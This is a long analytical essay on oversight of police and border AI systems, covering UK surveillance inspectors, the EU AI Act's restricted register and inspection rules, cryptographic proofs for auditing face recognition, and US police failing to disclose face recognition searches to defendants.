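One worry is that the inspectors will come to see things as the agency does. Computer Weekly reports that half of the British technology panel have backgrounds in the defence industry or intelligence services, and that at least two members had careers at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. The panel does not advertise its posts, and all members need the highest level of security clearance. Calder replies that members are there for their expertise and do not represent anyone. Former insiders may also know where to look.

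It is more worrying when an agency can influence who inspects it. IPCO once tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. According to Computer Weekly, MI5, the domestic security service, objected to his work with privacy groups and the appointment fell through. A court later found that the Home Office had unfairly refused him clearance. Letting applicants appeal to someone independent of the agencies would help, as would a rule that working for a campaign group is not in itself a reason to refuse clearance.

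Funding creates a similar problem, because the Home Office pays for IPCO, which inspects the Home Office's border and immigration officers. IPCO's allocation for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. In the same report, IPCO still criticised the Home Office, calling its lack of a plan to replace an ageing system for intercepted material "unacceptable." Even so, having Parliament set the budget directly would remove an obvious source of pressure.

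Inspectors may also depend on the agency to explain what they are looking at. In 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had given IPCO false information about its handling of a violent agent, and that IPCO, which said it had been "misled", had softened a critical draft report as a result. Computer Weekly reports that the technology panel has never used its legal power to demand information because it prefers to rely on trust. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International responded that trust must be backed by verification.

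Software is easier to verify than an informant's file. An inspector who can search the logs and run the program does not need to take an officer's word for what it does. I would therefore give direct access and full-time engineers priority over more briefings. Inspectors would still depend on the agency to some extent, since it could fail to mention that a system exists. Contracts and payment records can help to find undisclosed systems, and officials who knowingly mislead an inspector should face a penalty.

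The person affected still takes no part in the process. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner tells people about an error only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm. In 2024 the commissioner's office investigated nine potentially serious errors with communications data, in which police went to the wrong address while trying to help someone in crisis. It decided that none was serious enough to write to the people affected. A traveller who is searched on every trip might not meet the test either.

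People who ask an oversight body about their own case may not get a full answer. In 2023 a man called Horsfall asked IPCO whether anyone had reported errors involving prison authorities' records of his calls to his lawyers. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny it, and the High Court refused him permission to challenge that response. Norway's committee accepts complaints from the public, but it normally keeps secret whether someone was under surveillance, so a complainant may learn only whether the committee criticised the service.

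Inspectors can reduce the harm without revealing secrets. If they find the software confuses people with similar names, they can press the agency to correct every affected file, including those of people who never complained. But a traveller would have no chance to explain a suspicious trip, because she would not get even the gist of the case against her that special advocates rely on.

Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues argue in *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area* that good institutional design is not enough without legitimacy, transparency and several layers of accountability. For police and border systems, this means that inspection should not replace a defendant's right to examine the evidence. A law could also require inspectors to tell prosecutors and the court when they find a fault that might have affected a conviction. Otherwise, inspectors could be forbidden to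 disclose an error that might free someone.

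## How the EU AI Act supervises police and border systems out of public view

Most of the oversight bodies compared above could examine a visa office's software only if it involved national security or covert powers. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases supervision on what the software does. It lists high-risk uses of AI, and national authorities can inspect any system on the list, whether a bank or a border agency uses it. Nearly all of this supervision happens out of public view when the user is a police force or border agency. The Act is the most developed attempt so far to apply closed inspection to everyday police and border work.

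The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which has been in force since 27 July. The main change for police and border agencies is that the duties for their high-risk systems, which would have begun on 2 August 2026, now begin on 2 December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act with the changes, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation.

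### A visa-scoring tool

Suppose a migration agency builds a tool that scores visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay, much like the traffic-light tool the British Home Office dropped in 2020. Under the Act, the agency is the "provider" because it developed the system and the "deployer" because it uses it.

The agency first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses has a section on migration, asylum and border control, which covers lie detectors, tools that identify people, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum or visa applications. A visa score falls under both of the last two categories.

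A provider may still decide that a listed tool is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The civil liberties group Statewatch criticises this self-assessment in *Automating Authority*. The visa agency could not use this loophole, because a listed tool that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting from someone's personal data whether she will overstay is profiling. The loophole matters more for borderline tools. Statewatch reports that the EU's asylum agency has asked whether software that transcribes asylum interviews counts as high-risk. A provider could plausibly call transcription a narrow task, although a transcription error could lead to someone being refused asylum.

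Next, the agency must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. It has to test the tool before use, check the training data for bias, and write technical documentation that covers the tool's logic and its accuracy for different groups. It then assesses its own compliance, without an outside body, under a procedure called internal control. The same rule applies to companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software, so self-assessment is a weakness of the whole Act, although Statewatch lists it among the exemptions for security agencies.

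Face recognition systems get a stricter check if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. An outside body must then assess the system before anyone uses it. For systems used by police and immigration authorities, that body is the regulator that will later supervise the system, so the regulator would be reviewing its own decision. Canada and the Netherlands avoid this by using separate bodies.

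In urgent cases, police can start using a high-risk system before the assessment is complete and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard the results. A migration agency that does no police work would have to request authorisation before using one.

### The non-public register

Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must also register their use of them. Anyone can read most of the database. Article 49 puts police, migration and border systems in a closed section that only the European Commission and the supervising authorities can read. The closed entries also contain less information:

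| | Public employer's tool for ranking job applicants | Migration agency's tool for scoring visa applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the entry | Anyone | The Commission and supervising authorities |
| Provider, product name, purpose, status and countries of use | Yes | Yes |
| Data the tool uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Declaration that the tool complies with the Act | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
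| Summaries of the assessments of its effect on rights and privacy | Yes | No |

The closed section of the register holds less information than the public one, perhaps because the drafters wanted to limit the damage from a leak. A fear of helping people evade the tools does not explain the difference, since those people cannot read the closed section. An inspector who consults the register learns that a tool exists and what it is for, and has to ask for everything else.

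The entries contain the least information for tools that a provider has decided are not high-risk. The provider must still register them, but for police and border tools the entry omits the exception the provider relied on. The 2026 amendments also removed the summary of the provider's reasons from all such entries, including the public ones. An inspector who doubts the decision has to request the written assessment.

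Intelligence inspectors may not learn about a system if an agency fails to mention it. Even a register with few details solves this problem for supervisors under the Act, because they get the list without having to ask and leaving a high-risk tool off it breaks the law.

### Inspection on the agency's premises

Under Article 74, the national data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, supervises these systems. The Act calls this supervisor a market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law. Its inspectors have a right to see the documentation and the data that the provider used to train and test the tool. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have found that tests and audits based on the documents and data are not enough.

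This order is close to what vendors of DNA software argue for, with testing first, but it keeps the code available as a last resort. Article 74 does not mention a model's weights. A regulator that assesses a face recognition system before use can demand the trained model and its parameters if everything else fails, but one that inspects a visa scoring system would have to rely on its general powers under product safety law.

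The agency in the example built the tool itself, so under Article 78 the technical documentation stays on its premises. The agency must let inspectors see it immediately on request, or give them a copy, and only inspectors with the right level of security clearance may read either. The rule does not cover a tool bought from a company, because the company is then the provider and holds the documentation.

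Statewatch argues that this gives agencies control over the documents, and notes that the Act is unclear about what happens if an agency fails to provide them immediately. "Control" is a little strong, because the agency has no right to refuse. Inspectors' security clearance is probably a more serious obstacle. If a security service can influence who is cleared, as MI5 did when IPCO tried to hire Eric Kind, it can keep out an inspector it dislikes. Inspectors must also delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for its original purpose, which could make it harder to compare successive versions of a tool.

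If a police or border AI system breaks the rules, the regulator can order the agency to correct it or take it out of service. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can only recommend such steps, but it publishes edited reports on individual reviews. Articles 74 and 77 of the EU AI Act do not require national regulators to publish what they find.

The Commission's AI Office, by contrast, must publish the main content of its decisions when it finds that a company has broken the rules. Since the 2026 amendments, it has supervised companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If such a company sold the agency a visa tool, the AI Office would supervise the company and the national regulator would supervise the agency, so the public could learn more about the company's failings than about the agency's.

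### What equality bodies can ask for

Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documents. Before the 2026 amendments, they could request these directly and only had to inform the regulator. Now they ask the regulator, which must give them what they need for their work and, if necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer. This adds a step, but a small commission may find it easier to deal with a regulator than with an interior ministry.

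If the documents are not enough to determine whether a tool discriminates, the commission can ask the regulator to organise a technical test, and the regulator must closely involve the commission in it. The test could measure how much an applicant's nationality affects the score without making the tool public.

An equality commission's power to request documents may not cover the technical documentation of a tool that a police or border agency built itself. Article 78 allows only cleared staff of the regulator to read that documentation. Read literally, this excludes the commission even if its own lawyers have clearance, and it would have to rely on a test of the tool.

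The Act also limits the sharing of "sensitive operational data", which it defines as data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Regulators may not include this data when they exchange information about police and border systems. Police can withhold it from vendors, which the Act otherwise expects to monitor how their products perform after sale. A vendor that never learns which face matches led to wrongful arrests cannot work out how often its software causes them. Statewatch objects that the Act does not make clear who decides what counts as sensitive.

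### Whether the regulators have the right staff

Each member state chooses its own regulator, so the office that inspects police software differs from country to country. States had to publish contact details by 2 August 2025, and the Commission must publish a list of national contact points. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays in creating national governance frameworks among the reasons for amending the Act.

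Article 70 requires regulators to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but it does not require any of them to have security clearance. A country could therefore comply by employing skilled engineers who lack the clearance to open the visa agency's file. It could also call on the EU's panel of independent scientific experts, but Article 78 allows only the regulator's own staff to see the file, so those experts could not read it unless the regulator employed them.

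Outsiders may find it hard to check how many engineers with security clearance a regulator has. Every two years, member states report on their regulators' staff and budgets to the Commission, which passes the reports to a board of national representatives, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. Regulators are also likely to be short of money. Statewatch cites a 2021 European Data Protection Board study in which 80% of national data protection authorities had too little funding for their existing duties.

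### What falls outside the Act

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A visa office that screens applicants for security risks as part of its ordinary work is still covered by the Act, which lists security risk among the things a high-risk border tool might assess. If an intelligence service used the same software purely for counter-terrorism, the Act would not apply, and any scrutiny would have to come from an oversight body like the Dutch CTIVD. Statewatch expects disputes over this boundary to reach the EU's Court of Justice, and cites the academic Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who argues that the exemption conflicts with the court's existing case law.

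The Act also excludes foreign authorities and international organisations when they use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU, provided they offer adequate safeguards. Statewatch calls this a route for "data-laundering". It gives the example of Interpol, which is developing an analysis platform that is supposed to include facial matching. European police could send it data and use the results, even if the platform did not meet the Act's standards.

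The Act would give most people the visa tool scores little direct protection, because it covers affected people only if they are in the EU, and visa applicants usually apply from abroad. Statewatch points out that these applicants would have no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision, though data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights might give them one. The agency's own duties would still apply, so a regulator could inspect the tool.

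### The new dates

The date on which an agency starts using a system determines when the high-risk duties apply to it:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| A police or border tool that enters service from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| A public authority's tool that entered service before then | After a significant design change, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in the EU's large border and police databases that entered service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

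The agency could introduce its visa score in November 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply, provided it did not significantly change the design. If it waited until January 2028, it would have to comply from the first day. Before the amendments, the cut-off was 2 August 2026, so more tools now qualify for the long transition. Regulators have had their powers under Articles 74 and 77 since August 2026, but they have little to enforce against a tool like this one until the high-risk duties begin.

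The databases in the last row include the Visa Information System and ETIAS, the travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. Both will use algorithms to profile travellers for security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, will supervise the agencies that run these systems. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply, so Statewatch is not quite right to call the transition a total exemption until 2030. But the bans give travellers little protection. For instance, the ban on predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime does not extend to immigration or border control.

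### The governments' reasons and Statewatch's reply

The national security exemption reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 are meant to protect, among other things, criminal proceedings, public security and the inspections themselves. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and national frameworks, which they said made compliance more burdensome than expected.

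Police forces have also argued that the rules could stop them from using effective tools, and in May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly asked for exemptions. The pressure continued after the Act became law, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*. Ireland led a letter, backed by 23 member states, asking the Commission to give specific consideration to police uses such as biometric identification and saying that its guidelines on the Act should not undermine law enforcement capabilities. The guidelines will influence how providers interpret exceptions like the one for narrow procedural tasks. According to Statewatch, Ireland had already opted out of some of the Act's provisions on police cooperation.

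Statewatch thinks the Act has lowered a "silicon curtain" between the public and police AI. It obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, a little-known group of European police officers, took credit for changes to the governments' negotiating position, including exceptions to the "mandatory publishing" of police systems. The exceptions may be justified, since police may know best how disclosure would harm their work, but officers who would have had to disclose their tools helped write the exceptions in private, where the public could not question their reasons.

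Statewatch accepts that police may need to keep details of particular investigations secret, and asks only that the public know what methods police use. The EU could partly meet this request without a new reporting duty, because the closed section of the database already records each tool's name, maker and purpose.

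## The case for technical proof without disclosure

A register, whether public or closed, records only what an agency reports about its tool. An inspector still has to check that the version on the server today is the one that produced a traveller's score last year, and the traveller has to trust the inspector. Some computer scientists think cryptography can replace part of that trust while keeping the system secret.

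Kroll, Huey and colleagues brought this idea into the legal literature in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A traveller pulled aside at an airport could read the published rule and still not know whether officers had applied it to her or picked her on a whim. They thought the goal should be "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency fixes its rules in advance and applies them consistently to everyone.

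### The visa lottery

The main example is an American lottery that awards about 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department at first announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors, and some applicants suspect the lottery of favouring certain people. Publishing the program would not settle whether the draw was fair, because the program took its random numbers from the operating system and nobody could repeat the draw. Publishing the applications would expose people who may not want anyone to know they applied.

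Kroll and colleagues would have the department publish a digital fingerprint of the software long before the draw, and another of the applications. A public ceremony would then supply one random number, from which the program would calculate all the others. Finally, the department would publish a proof that this software, run on these applications, had chosen the announced winners. They acknowledge that it would still be hard to prove that officials had not added fake applicants whose places they could give away.

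Fixing the random number in advance would also help with DNA software. Cybergenetics once got four very different likelihood ratios from the same sample, so an analyst who can rerun a program freely could choose the ratio that best suits the prosecution.

### Three tools

A cryptographic commitment is a short published string of characters that fixes which version of a file an agency used. The agency produces it by putting the file and a long random number into a standard function. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same one. The random number prevents people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, anyone could compute the strings for all the match thresholds from 0 to 100 and see which one the agency had published.

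Later the agency can hand the file and the random number to a judge or inspector, who recalculates the string and checks that it matches the original. The calculation costs almost nothing to run. An agency that cannot produce a matching file has lost it or lied about it, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker who may not see the file that someone carried out a computation correctly, and reveals nothing else. Suppose Anna has coloured a map in three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince Ben of this without showing him the colouring. She swaps the colours around at random and publishes a commitment to the colour of each country. Ben picks a border, Anna reveals the colours of the two countries on either side of it, and he sees that they differ. Then she swaps the colours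 again and they repeat the process.

If the map has 100 borders and Anna has made a mistake at one of them, Ben has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it in each round. The chance that he misses it in all 2,000 rounds is about one in 500 million. He never learns the colouring, because the colours he sees in one round are unrelated to those in the next. Mathematicians can turn a claim like "this hidden program gave this photograph this score" into a puzzle of the same kind. Modern systems use faster algebra and put the whole proof into one file that anyone can check.

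A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs an agreed test and signs the result. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system for testing AI models this way (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The auditor loads an encrypted test and the developer loads an encrypted model, so the auditor never gets a copy of the model and the developer cannot prepare for the questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score along with fingerprints of the model and the test.

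### A disputed face match

Suppose a police force uses cameras at a railway station to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and the vendor will not release the software's weights. Officers stop a man who says he is not the person on the list. The force could have prepared for his complaint as follows:

1. Before the first deployment, the force publishes a commitment to the weights, the program that prepares the photographs, and the match threshold. The threshold has to be included because the same software can be fair at one setting and biased at another.
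2. An auditor and the vendor use an enclave to run an error test. The auditor supplies photographs of 3,000 people who are not on the test's watchlist, and the software passes if it wrongly flags none of them. Software that wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000 would pass only about 5% of the time. The enclave signs the result and the model's fingerprint.
3. When the cameras flag the man, the system records his photograph, the watchlist photograph, the score and the time. The force sends a commitment to that record to an outside body the same day.
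4. After he complains, the vendor produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives the recorded score for those two photographs. The auditor checks the proof, and checks that the model's fingerprint matches both the published one and the one on the test result.

The auditor now knows, without having seen the weights, that the same model passed the test and produced the match. The man's lawyers could make the same checks. They would see nothing secret, so there would be no need for an order like the one that stops Nathaniel Adams from discussing STRmix.

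Researchers have built parts of this system. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) covers the last stage of a match for five face recognition models, proving that two faceprints are close enough to pass the threshold. It does not prove that the network produced those faceprints from the photographs, so someone could substitute a different network. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's work one layer at a time, and its checker compares the model's fingerprint with the announced one.

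Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the vendor would first have to round the weights. Rounding could push a borderline score over the threshold, so the force would have to use the rounded version in operations as well as in the test.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar scheme for DNA evidence. A regulator digitally signs a description of the program it has approved. Prosecutors who present a result must then prove that a program with that signature produced it from the case data. This could remove the doubt that arose in *Ellis* about whether the running program matched the code the experts saw. The regulator would also have to decide how much a lab could change the program before it needed new approval. New York apparently left that decision to its medical examiner's staff when they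 changed FST.

Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, built a working prototype that applies zero-knowledge proofs to software police use covertly to find evidence on file-sharing networks. A defence expert could challenge the police account of what the software did and check the answers without seeing the software. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further and proposes using such proofs to hold agencies to secret rules.

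### What the tools cost

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow to produce because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, using much larger numbers than AI chips are designed for. *zkComposer* (2026) measured this with a small language model on a 192-core machine. The model took 0.09 seconds to produce 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Checking a proof is much quicker. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388.3 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check.

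That paper also offers a method that needs less computation, and an auditor can check the result in about 12 milliseconds. It uses a small sample of the model's internal values and assumes that a different model would have produced noticeably different ones. The assumption may be reasonable, but a defence lawyer would have more room to dispute it.

The computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs seems to be falling quickly. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs, and judged that they required far too much computation for the largest models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), published two months later, still describes proving as the bottleneck. But it lists a system called Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics chip. That is about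 20 times faster per token than an earlier system with a 13-billion-parameter model, although the two used different hardware and settings.

Face recognition networks are much smaller than these language models. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reports that proofs for image models of roughly that size take tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, proving all 353,000 comparisons that Essex Police made in 22 recent deployments would take about four months on one machine. Proving only the 173 alerts would take about an hour and a half. Computing time is therefore a poor reason for refusing to prove a disputed match.

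A proof could replace the enclave in the error test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed language model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. Xia and colleagues put the proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model at 131 seconds per 512-token input, and the checking time at less than half a second. If proving took 30 seconds per photograph, a test on 3,000 faces would take about 25 hours to prove.

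Enclaves are faster but have drawbacks. Schnabl and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves, which cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as on a graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, which lowered its scores, though a face recognition network should fit more easily. They expect that enclaves on graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

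The more serious drawback is that everyone has to trust the hardware maker, because a flaw in the chip could leak the model or let someone forge a result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. That makes forgery harder but leaks more likely, since one faulty enclave could expose the model.

### What a proof leaves out

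A proof can show that an agency followed a rule even if the rule is bad. The Home Office could have proved that its traffic-light tool applied the same rules to every visa applicant, even though those rules based the score partly on nationality. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a policy good, but add that an agency could also prove some forms of fairness, for example that changing an applicant's sex would not change the score. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, a watchlist could contain too many people from one neighbourhood because police patrol it more heavily, and every step in the railway station example would still succeed.

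Someone also has to choose the test. Suppose that only 150 of the 3,000 people in the error test are Black, and that the software wrongly flags 1% of Black people and nobody else. The software would still have more than a one in five chance of passing with no mistakes.

The pass mark matters just as much. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*, College of Policing guidance suggests that about one false match in 1,000 is acceptable. At that rate, the Essex deployments could have produced 353 false alerts. The force reported none, and received only half that many alerts in total. A test of false alerts also doesn't measure how many people on the watchlist the software misses. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Cambridge researchers found the Essex system identified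 only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold in use.

Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof about the wrong data is meaningless. If an officer uploads a blurred photograph, the vendor can prove that the software gave it a high score, but this doesn't show that the match is right. They also point out that people who read whole documents sometimes find problems they were not looking for, while a proof covers only the question somebody thought to ask. Agencies might use proofs to avoid disclosures they would otherwise have made, so it matters that Bamberger and colleagues, who include Rebecca Wexler, offer their DNA scheme only for programs with a legitimate reason for secrecy, which they think FST lacked.

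No proof is possible for a search that nobody recorded. Software could refuse to show a result until it had logged the search, and could number the entries to expose gaps, but an officer could still use a different tool. The log also has to be accurate. Alajaji and Maass (2026), in *The High Crime of "LMAO"*, blame weak audits, among other things, for letting American police use licence-plate databases to track people over minor complaints and personal whims. A commitment would stop an officer from changing the recorded reason for a search afterwards, but not from entering a false reason in the first place.

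### Use by police and border agencies

No police force or border agency appears to have adopted any of these tools to let outsiders check its AI systems. The closest project is described in *Innovative and Secure Data Processing*, from CAOE, a centre at Arizona State University. The project combines cryptography with enclaves, and its team has consulted US Customs and Border Protection, but it is meant to process encrypted data faster, not to audit models.

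Zero-knowledge proofs are further along in other fields. Stapelberg (2025) announced in *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance* that Google was releasing its software for proving someone's age as open source. Age checks are an easier case, because everyone agrees on what "over 18" means. The person supplying the proof also benefits, because she can keep her other details private. A police force would be paying for a system whose main use is to expose its own mistakes, so it is unlikely to build one unless a law, a court or a contract requires it.

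Kroll and colleagues stress that designers have to build these tools in from the start. A defendant like Willie Lynch could not use them, because in 2015 nobody committed to the software or recorded the search in a verifiable form. Publishing commitments is the easy part and needs no new research. A police force could publish one with every software update, and the EU could ask for one in each entry in its register.

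## Whether people learn that a system was used on them

A cryptographic proof about a face match does not help a defendant who does not know about the match. Nor does a protective order, because a lawyer has to ask for the software before a judge can decide who may see it. Publication and closed inspection can uncover faults without anyone notifying the people affected, but those people still cannot contest their own results. The value of defence review therefore depends on how often agencies tell people that they used a system on them, and the best evidence suggests that American police seldom do.

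### From a match to a charge

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his gun. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) describes what the police did next. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which searched for a match and found none. An investigator there offered to try again with a better image, but the detectives sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there chose a still, searched the department's own databases and returned a photograph of Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

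The New Jersey detectives put Arteaga's photograph into two sets of six and showed one set to the employee and the other to the shop's manager. Both women picked Arteaga, and a grand jury charged him with robbery. The trial judge later wrote that the identifications had justified the arrest, and that the software had at most supplied a photograph for the line-up.

A police report can accurately describe a witness picking someone from a line-up and leave out the face recognition search that came before it. Sometimes police also mislead about how they found the suspect. In 2022, a Louisiana detective applying for a warrant to arrest Quran Reid, a Georgia man, swore that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Reid. The source was face recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail over thefts in Louisiana, which he said he had never visited, and learned about the software from his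 lawyer. The sheriff's office later paid him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

The omission matters because a search makes the later identification weaker evidence. Suppose a witness would pick the real robber out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police put an innocent man in the line-up because of an anonymous tip, the witness might pick him 6% of the time, so an identification has a likelihood ratio of 10. If software instead found him by searching millions of photographs for the closest resemblance, he would look much more like the robber. The witness might then pick him 30% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2. These percentages are illustrative, but the ratio will fall as software gets better at finding innocent people who look like the culprit. Jurors who hear about the identification but not the search will probably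 overrate it, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know about the search cannot correct them.

### How often police disclose a search

The best count comes from The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). Its reporters requested records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using face recognition. Thirty departments in 15 states supplied incident reports and arrest warrants for more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters then checked whether public court documents mentioned the software, and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached said they had not known that police used it.

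Some of the reports gave other explanations for how police had identified a suspect. Police in Evansville, Indiana, wrote that they had recognised a man by his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, credited "investigative databases". Internal records showed that face recognition had helped to identify both men.

The only precise disclosure rate comes from Miami, because police there kept detailed logs. They had used the software 2,500 times since 2020, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Police or prosecutors had told about a dozen of the people arrested, or 1 in 16, that it had been used. The department said that in some of these cases officers had used the software for purposes other than identifying a suspect, such as finding the social media accounts of someone they already knew, but it did not say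 how many. The rate for cases in which officers used it to identify a suspect could therefore be somewhat different.

The Post could not reach everyone, so a few more defendants may have known. But its sample probably makes the police look better than they are, because it includes only departments that had admitted using the technology and were willing to release case files. More than two thirds of the departments it asked did not release any.

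Miami's state attorney said police had also not told her office about the software in the vast majority of cases. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defence, and later rulings make them responsible for learning what the police know. That duty does little to help defendants if the police leave a search out of the file and nobody thinks to ask about it.

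Police also treat face recognition matches as more than leads. *Arrested by AI*, a second Post investigation, found at least 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. According to a summary of the investigation, *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*, the reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records, and 23 of those gave enough detail to judge. Nearly two thirds of those 23 departments had therefore made such an arrest at least once, but the figure does not show what share of arrests this affected.

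The number of known wrongful arrests is even less informative. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother arrested on a Maryland warrant, as the fourteenth known case in the United States. But people are counted only after they find out that software was involved, so where police conceal their searches, the count will stay low however often the software is wrong.

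### Why police do not mention it

Most of the departments that supplied records to the Post would not explain their silence, but five defended it. The usual argument is that there is nothing to disclose, because a match is only a lead and officers never arrest anyone based on it. However, 15 departments did arrest people without other evidence. The claim that there is nothing to disclose is also legally doubtful, because *Brady* covers information that could discredit a witness or an investigation, even if prosecutors never planned to use it. American courts disagree about whether *Brady* covers face matches.

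Pflugerville's spokeswoman said that detectives use many tools and do not list each one in a report. That is reasonable for a search of vehicle registrations, but less so for facial recognition, which can pick out a stranger because he resembles someone else.

In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result carries the message "Please do not document this investigative lead." A senior officer said that Florida exempts investigative techniques from its public disclosure laws, and that the department would reveal the source if somebody asked in a criminal case. Defence lawyers could ask in every case with very little effort. But an exemption from disclosure to the general public is a weak reason to keep a technique from someone police have charged.

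Vendors' terms may also discourage disclosure. Clearview AI searches billions of images from the web, and contracts that the Post obtained say police may not use its results as evidence or in "any court filing". A detective who followed that rule literally could not mention the search in a warrant application.

Defence lawyers suspect a less respectable motive for this silence. An assistant public defender in Minnesota said police probably want to avoid arguing about the technology's reliability. One of her colleagues had persuaded a judge to exclude a match on the ground that the software did not "consistently produce accurate results". Outsiders cannot prove that this is the motive, but staying silent does let departments avoid the argument.

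### What courts have ordered

Arteaga's lawyers did find out about the search, and asked for 13 items. These included the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, the image the police submitted, any edits to it, the full list of candidates with their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. The prosecution supplied the scored candidates and the matched photograph. The trial judge refused the rest because the New York police held it and prosecutors were not going to mention the software at trial.

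The New Jersey Appellate Division, which had decided *Pickett* two years earlier, reversed the trial court's decision in June 2023. It treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. It allowed the witnesses' identifications as evidence, but held that Arteaga needed the information he had requested to challenge them. The court reasoned that if the software had chosen the wrong man, a line-up built around him "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose," and that the software's other candidates might include the real robber.

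The New York police still declined to hand over the information. New Jersey prosecutors then reduced the charges, and Arteaga, who had been in jail for four years, pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery. He maintains his innocence and told the Post that he wanted to get back to his two children. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence against him. As in *Ellis*, the defendant won the argument about disclosure, but no jury heard the result.

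The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the precedent three years later in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case. An informant had identified a man in security footage as "Fat Daddy" and given police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through face recognition and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. But in one search Miles came eighth out of ten candidates, and in another, photographs of him filled the first five places. The state police had no record of any request, so it was unclear who had run the searches.

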